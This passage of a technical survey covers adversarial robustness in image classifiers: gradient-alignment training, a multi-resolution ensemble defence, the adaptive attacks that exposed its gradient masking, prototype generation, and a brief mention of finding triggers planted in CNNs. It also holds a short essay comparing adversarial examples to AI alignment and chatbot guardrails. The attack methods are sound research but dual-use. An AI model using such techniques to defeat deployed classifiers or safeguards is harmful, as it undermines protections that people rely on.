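*On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) reports that adversarial training with a very small perturbation budget produces gradients that align with human perception, although the networks are not very robust. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) distinguishes weak, intermediate and excessive robustness, and finds that this alignment is strongest at the intermediate level. Its explanation is that these networks resist changes that lead away from realistic images but still respond to changes that turn one realistic image into another. A network that resists both kinds of change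 loses the information it needs to tell classes apart.

### Training for human-looking gradients

If robustness tends to bring human-looking gradients, perhaps human-looking gradients also bring robustness. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested this by training networks to have such gradients without showing them any attacked images. For each training image $x$ and each class $c$, they chose a direction $g_c(x)$ that should make the image look more like that class. They then minimised

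$$L(x,y) + \lambda\sum_c\Big(1-\cos\big(\nabla_x s_c(x),\,g_c(x)\big)\Big)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second is smallest when the gradient of every class score points in the chosen direction.

In three of their four methods, the direction points from the image $x$ towards a representative picture $r_c$ of the class, so $g_c(x) = r_c - x$. The representative was one arbitrary photograph from the class, the average of all the class's photographs, or the photograph in a limited set that was nearest to $x$.

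These targets are closely related to prototypes. The gradient of $-\tfrac12\|x-r_c\|^2$ is $r_c - x$, so with a fixed representative $r_c$ per class, the extra loss pushes the network towards measuring pixel distance to a prototype, as the GLVQ classifiers with provable margins do. But the loss controls only the gradient's direction, and only at the training images, so the GLVQ guarantee doesn't carry over to the network.

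The fourth method used a *diffusion model*, an image generator trained to remove noise from pictures. Ganz and colleagues compared how the model would clean up a noisy image with and without the information that it shows, say, a horse. Changing the image in the direction of the difference between the two results should make it more horse-like.

The table gives their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. All figures are percentages, and the attack is AutoAttack.

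| Training | Clean | $\ell_2$, budget 0.5 | $\ell_\infty$, budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Towards one photograph per class | 79.5 | 46.6 | 13.5 |
| Towards the class average | 81.4 | 47.3 | 11.2 |
| Towards the nearest photograph | 80.7 | 42.1 | 7.5 |
| Diffusion directions | 78.6 | 55.4 | 24.0 |
| Adversarial training, $\ell_2$ | 86.8 | 60.8 | 19.6 |
| Adversarial training, $\ell_\infty$ | 82.5 | 56.6 | 37.6 |

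This is much better than the 2019 classifiers with distant class centres, probably because the gradient loss, unlike the earlier losses, controls how scores respond when the picture changes. In a toy example, Ganz and colleagues placed two classes of points along a line and trained one small network in the ordinary way and another with nearest-neighbour directions. Both classified every test point correctly, but the ordinary network's boundary ran so close to the line that a small sideways push could move a point across the boundary. PGD reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to zero and the other network's to 75.5%.

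When the $\ell_\infty$ budget doubled to 16/255, accuracy with the diffusion directions also fell, from 24.0% to 1.9%, as it should if the robustness is real. An adaptive attack would still be a useful check, because the training shapes the gradients that attacks use.

It is less clear that these gradients help because they look recognisable to humans. On the ResNet-18, one arbitrary photograph per class worked about as well as the class average, so a more typical representative brought no clear advantage. The diffusion directions did better, and raising $\lambda$ made the pictures more recognisable and the networks more robust. But raising $\lambda$ also constrains the network more strongly overall. Training the gradients towards equally consistent but meaningless directions would help to separate the effect of recognisability from that of the stronger constraint.

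Ganz and colleagues also report that their method beat adversarial training in some settings. One was STL, which has only 5,000 training images. There, the diffusion directions gave 74.8% clean accuracy and 43.5% under an $\ell_\infty$ attack of 4/255, compared with 54.9% and 28.3% for adversarial training. For a vision transformer trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, they gave 61.0% accuracy under the $\ell_2$ attack, compared with 43.0% for adversarial training. Adversarial training usually needs a lot of data, so these may be real advantages.

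Their comparisons on CIFAR-10 are less convincing because the adversarial training seems to have been weak. Their adversarially trained ResNet-18 had 37.6% accuracy at 8/255, while Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues obtained 48.2% with the same kind of network. Adding the gradient loss to TRADES raised accuracy from 43.5% to 45.8% on a much larger network, but Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues got 49.0% from TRADES on a ResNet-18. The gain might disappear with a stronger baseline.

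### An ensemble of blurry copies

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, proposed the "Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis", which states that a model will be robust if the attacks on it usually look meaningful to people. They supported it with a classifier that produced recognisable class images and, when measured with AutoAttack, was about as robust as the best adversarially trained networks.

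The classifier imitates human vision, in which the eyes move constantly and most of the scene is blurred. It makes four copies of each picture, at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, adds random noise, shifts and colour changes, then enlarges the copies to the same size and feeds all four to the network at once. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also trained a simple classifier on the features at each layer, so that they could combine the layers' predictions.

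They had found that an attack on the final output hardly affects the votes of most earlier layers, much as Su and colleagues found with class means. They also attacked the layers directly, which the earlier study had not done. At a budget of 8/255, the accuracy of the attacked layer fell to zero, even for early layers. The early layers are therefore not robust by themselves, and the defence depends on how hard it is to fool many layers at once.

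A new rule called CrossMax combines the votes. As a hypothetical example, suppose an attacker has fooled only the third of three layers.

| Layer | Score for "cat" | Score for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 2 |
| Second | 4 | 2 |
| Third | 0 | 20 |

The average score is 3 for "cat" and 8 for "dog", so one badly fooled layer decides the label. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, which gives (cat, dog) scores of (0, −3), (0, −2) and (−20, 0). It then subtracts each class's highest remaining score, which changes nothing here. Finally, it takes the median for each class, 0 for "cat" and −2 for "dog", so the label is "cat". For the layers of a single network, Fort and Lakshminarayanan used the third-highest value instead of the median.

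Their strongest version without adversarial training combined three such networks. It scored about 72% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, both at 8/255. Light adversarial training raised these figures to 78% and 51%. When they published this in August 2024, the top RobustBench scores were 73.71% on CIFAR-10 and 42.67% on CIFAR-100. Nearly all the top entries used adversarial training, so matching them without it would have been a major advance. However, the CIFAR-10 figures came from only 128 test images, so chance could shift them by several points.

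In 400 steps, a plain grey image became a recognisable picture of a class. Fort and Lakshminarayanan showed four such pictures for each of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 to rule out cherry-picking. An attack with a very large budget turned a picture of a pear into one of two apples by drawing an edge down the middle, and turned a cloud into a snowy mountain.

### What stronger attacks found

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the released version of the classifier, confirmed its high AutoAttack scores, and then attacked it with better methods. The table gives accuracy in percent on 100 test images at 8/255, averaged over ten runs because the classifier's noise is random.

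| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| PGD on a copy that averages the layers' votes | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| Same, with gradients averaged over the random noise | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| Same, with more steps and a different loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Best of this attack and a second adaptive one | 10.9 | 13.6 |

The big drop in the fourth row shows that CrossMax caused gradient masking, since an attacker could find adversarial examples on a simpler copy and use them against the full system. The random noise also made the search for adversarial examples harder, because the loss changed sharply from one step to the next.

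Zhang and colleagues also tested the original attack on a classifier modified so that every image had an adversarial example nearby. The attack found one for only 60% of images, so its failures on the real classifier were poor evidence of robustness.

The recognisable class images do not rule out this problem, although they had seemed to. Tsipras and colleagues had similarly argued, for adversarial training, that if following the gradient turns one class into another, the gradient is probably a good guide for an attack as well. But a class image needs only a rough direction over a long distance, whereas an attack with a small budget needs an accurate gradient close to the original image. The ensemble's loss surface could slope towards "cat" overall and still be too jagged near the original image for an attack to follow. Zhang and colleagues point out that attacks on an earlier defence, ME-Net,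 were also interpretable even though its robustness was low.

Zhang and colleagues' first version had a serious mistake. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds and measured each round's budget from the previous round's output instead of the original image, so the total change could reach 160/255. The figures above come from the corrected version. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, describes finding this bug and reports a preliminary robust accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version that uses all 54 layers. Even this upper bound is far below the original 48%. Zhang and colleagues could not test the versions with adversarial training because Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released them.

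Fort also questions whether every successful attack is a failure of the model. Two attacks within the 8/255 budget changed the model's answer from "house" to "road" and from "sea" to "mountain". A lecture audience, choosing from a short list of classes, mostly agreed with the new labels. If a change misleads people too, it is odd to count it against the model. But these are only two examples, and CIFAR images are so small that some are ambiguous before any attack. Zhang and colleagues found that some of their attacks looked meaningful, such as a cat that became dog-like, while others did not. Testing people on a random sample of successful attacks would show how often the attacks change their answers too.

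The hypothesis therefore does not hold in general. The classifier has recognisable class images and some robustness without adversarial training, but stronger attacks removed most of the robustness measured with AutoAttack.

### A small version of AI alignment?

*Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision* (Fort, 2024) treats adversarial examples as a small version of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. Fort argues that both involve conveying something people cannot fully write down. For images, this is how people see, and for general AI systems, it is their values and preferences. In both cases, training on examples produces good average agreement, which hides failures that very rarely occur by chance but are easy for a determined attacker to find. Fort compares adversarial training to the safety guardrails on chatbots, since both patch known failures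 one at a time. Fort considers vision a good place to start because it is the easier problem and has clear benchmarks.

The ensemble's history supports part of the analogy, since it passed a fixed set of tests and then failed when people searched for its weaknesses. But a solution for images might not work for alignment. Researchers can test a classifier because they know the correct label and have agreed on a budget, while much of the difficulty of alignment is deciding what counts as correct. Fort's example of the house and the road suggests even the budget can be a poor substitute for human judgement.

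### Class images from ordinary networks

An ordinary network can also produce recognisable class images if the search discourages noise. Fort and Lakshminarayanan generated such images from seven ordinary ImageNet classifiers by building each picture as a sum of layers, from a single colour up to full resolution, while adding noise and small shifts. The coarse layers cannot contain fine noise, so the search favours larger shapes. The noise-like pictures from ordinary networks therefore partly reflect how researchers searched, and a recognisable picture is weak evidence that the network is robust.

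If the search favours natural-looking pictures, however, they may reflect the search more than the network. In *Prototype Generation*, Tagade and Rumbelow (2023) tried to check this. They start from random noise and adjust it until the network assigns all classes about the same probability. They then raise one class score while randomly rotating, shifting and resizing the picture at each step, and penalise large differences between neighbouring pixels.

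Geirhos and colleagues (2023) had objected that such pictures reach a high score by activating a network in unnatural ways. To test this, Tagade and Rumbelow averaged the activations of 100 real photographs from each of 11 ImageNet classes. They ranked the activations at each layer by size and measured how well the ranking for a generated picture matched the ranking for the average, with 1 being a perfect match.

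| Picture compared with the class average | ResNet-18 | InceptionV1 |
|---|---|---|
| Generated class image | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Real photograph of the same class | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Real photograph of another class | 0.41 | 0.40 |

An older method scored only 0.22 to 0.33 for three example classes on ResNet-18, so the new pictures activate the network much more naturally. They also score higher than real photographs, but this is not very remarkable, because each photograph's background and pose pull it away from the average, and a picture of a class's common features should be closer to it. The measure also separates classes poorly, since a photograph of the wrong class scores only about 0.1 less than one of the right class. A high score can show that a picture activates most layers naturally, but it is weak evidence that the picture contains what the network uses to recognise that class.

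A better test of class images is to use them to predict a network's mistakes. The class image for "academic gown" on ResNet-18 contained a light-skinned face, so Tagade and Rumbelow predicted that the network would do worse on darker-skinned people in gowns. It correctly labelled 72.5% of pictures of lighter-skinned people and 60% of pictures of darker-skinned people, but with 50 pictures per group, chance could easily produce a gap of that size. Their second prediction had stronger support. The class image for "mortarboard" showed much less of a face, so they expected the network to confuse mortarboards with gowns when a face was present. Accuracy was 92.3% without a face and 70.5% with one, and the average probability of "academic gown" rose from 0.05 to 0.25.

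A single class image can also miss features that raise the class's score. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) describes a contest in which people used generated pictures to identify a trigger, a pattern planted in a network to force a particular label. It notes that Prototype Generation may struggle to find triggers on a large scale, because a class usually has many natural features that also raise its score. Tagade and Rumbelow acknowledge that their method does not protect against the manipulation Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated, in which someone alters a network so that its class images are misleading.

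These methods need no access to the training images, which could be useful where the images are confidential. *ProDG* (2026), which generates prototypes from a finished network's weights, gives healthcare as an example. But a recognisable class image can reveal confidential information. Helland and VanHoudnos noticed that class images for "horse" from adversarially trained networks often included a rider, and about 20% of the horses in the CIFAR-10 training set have one. Someone with only the network's weights could have learned that some of the training images showed riders.
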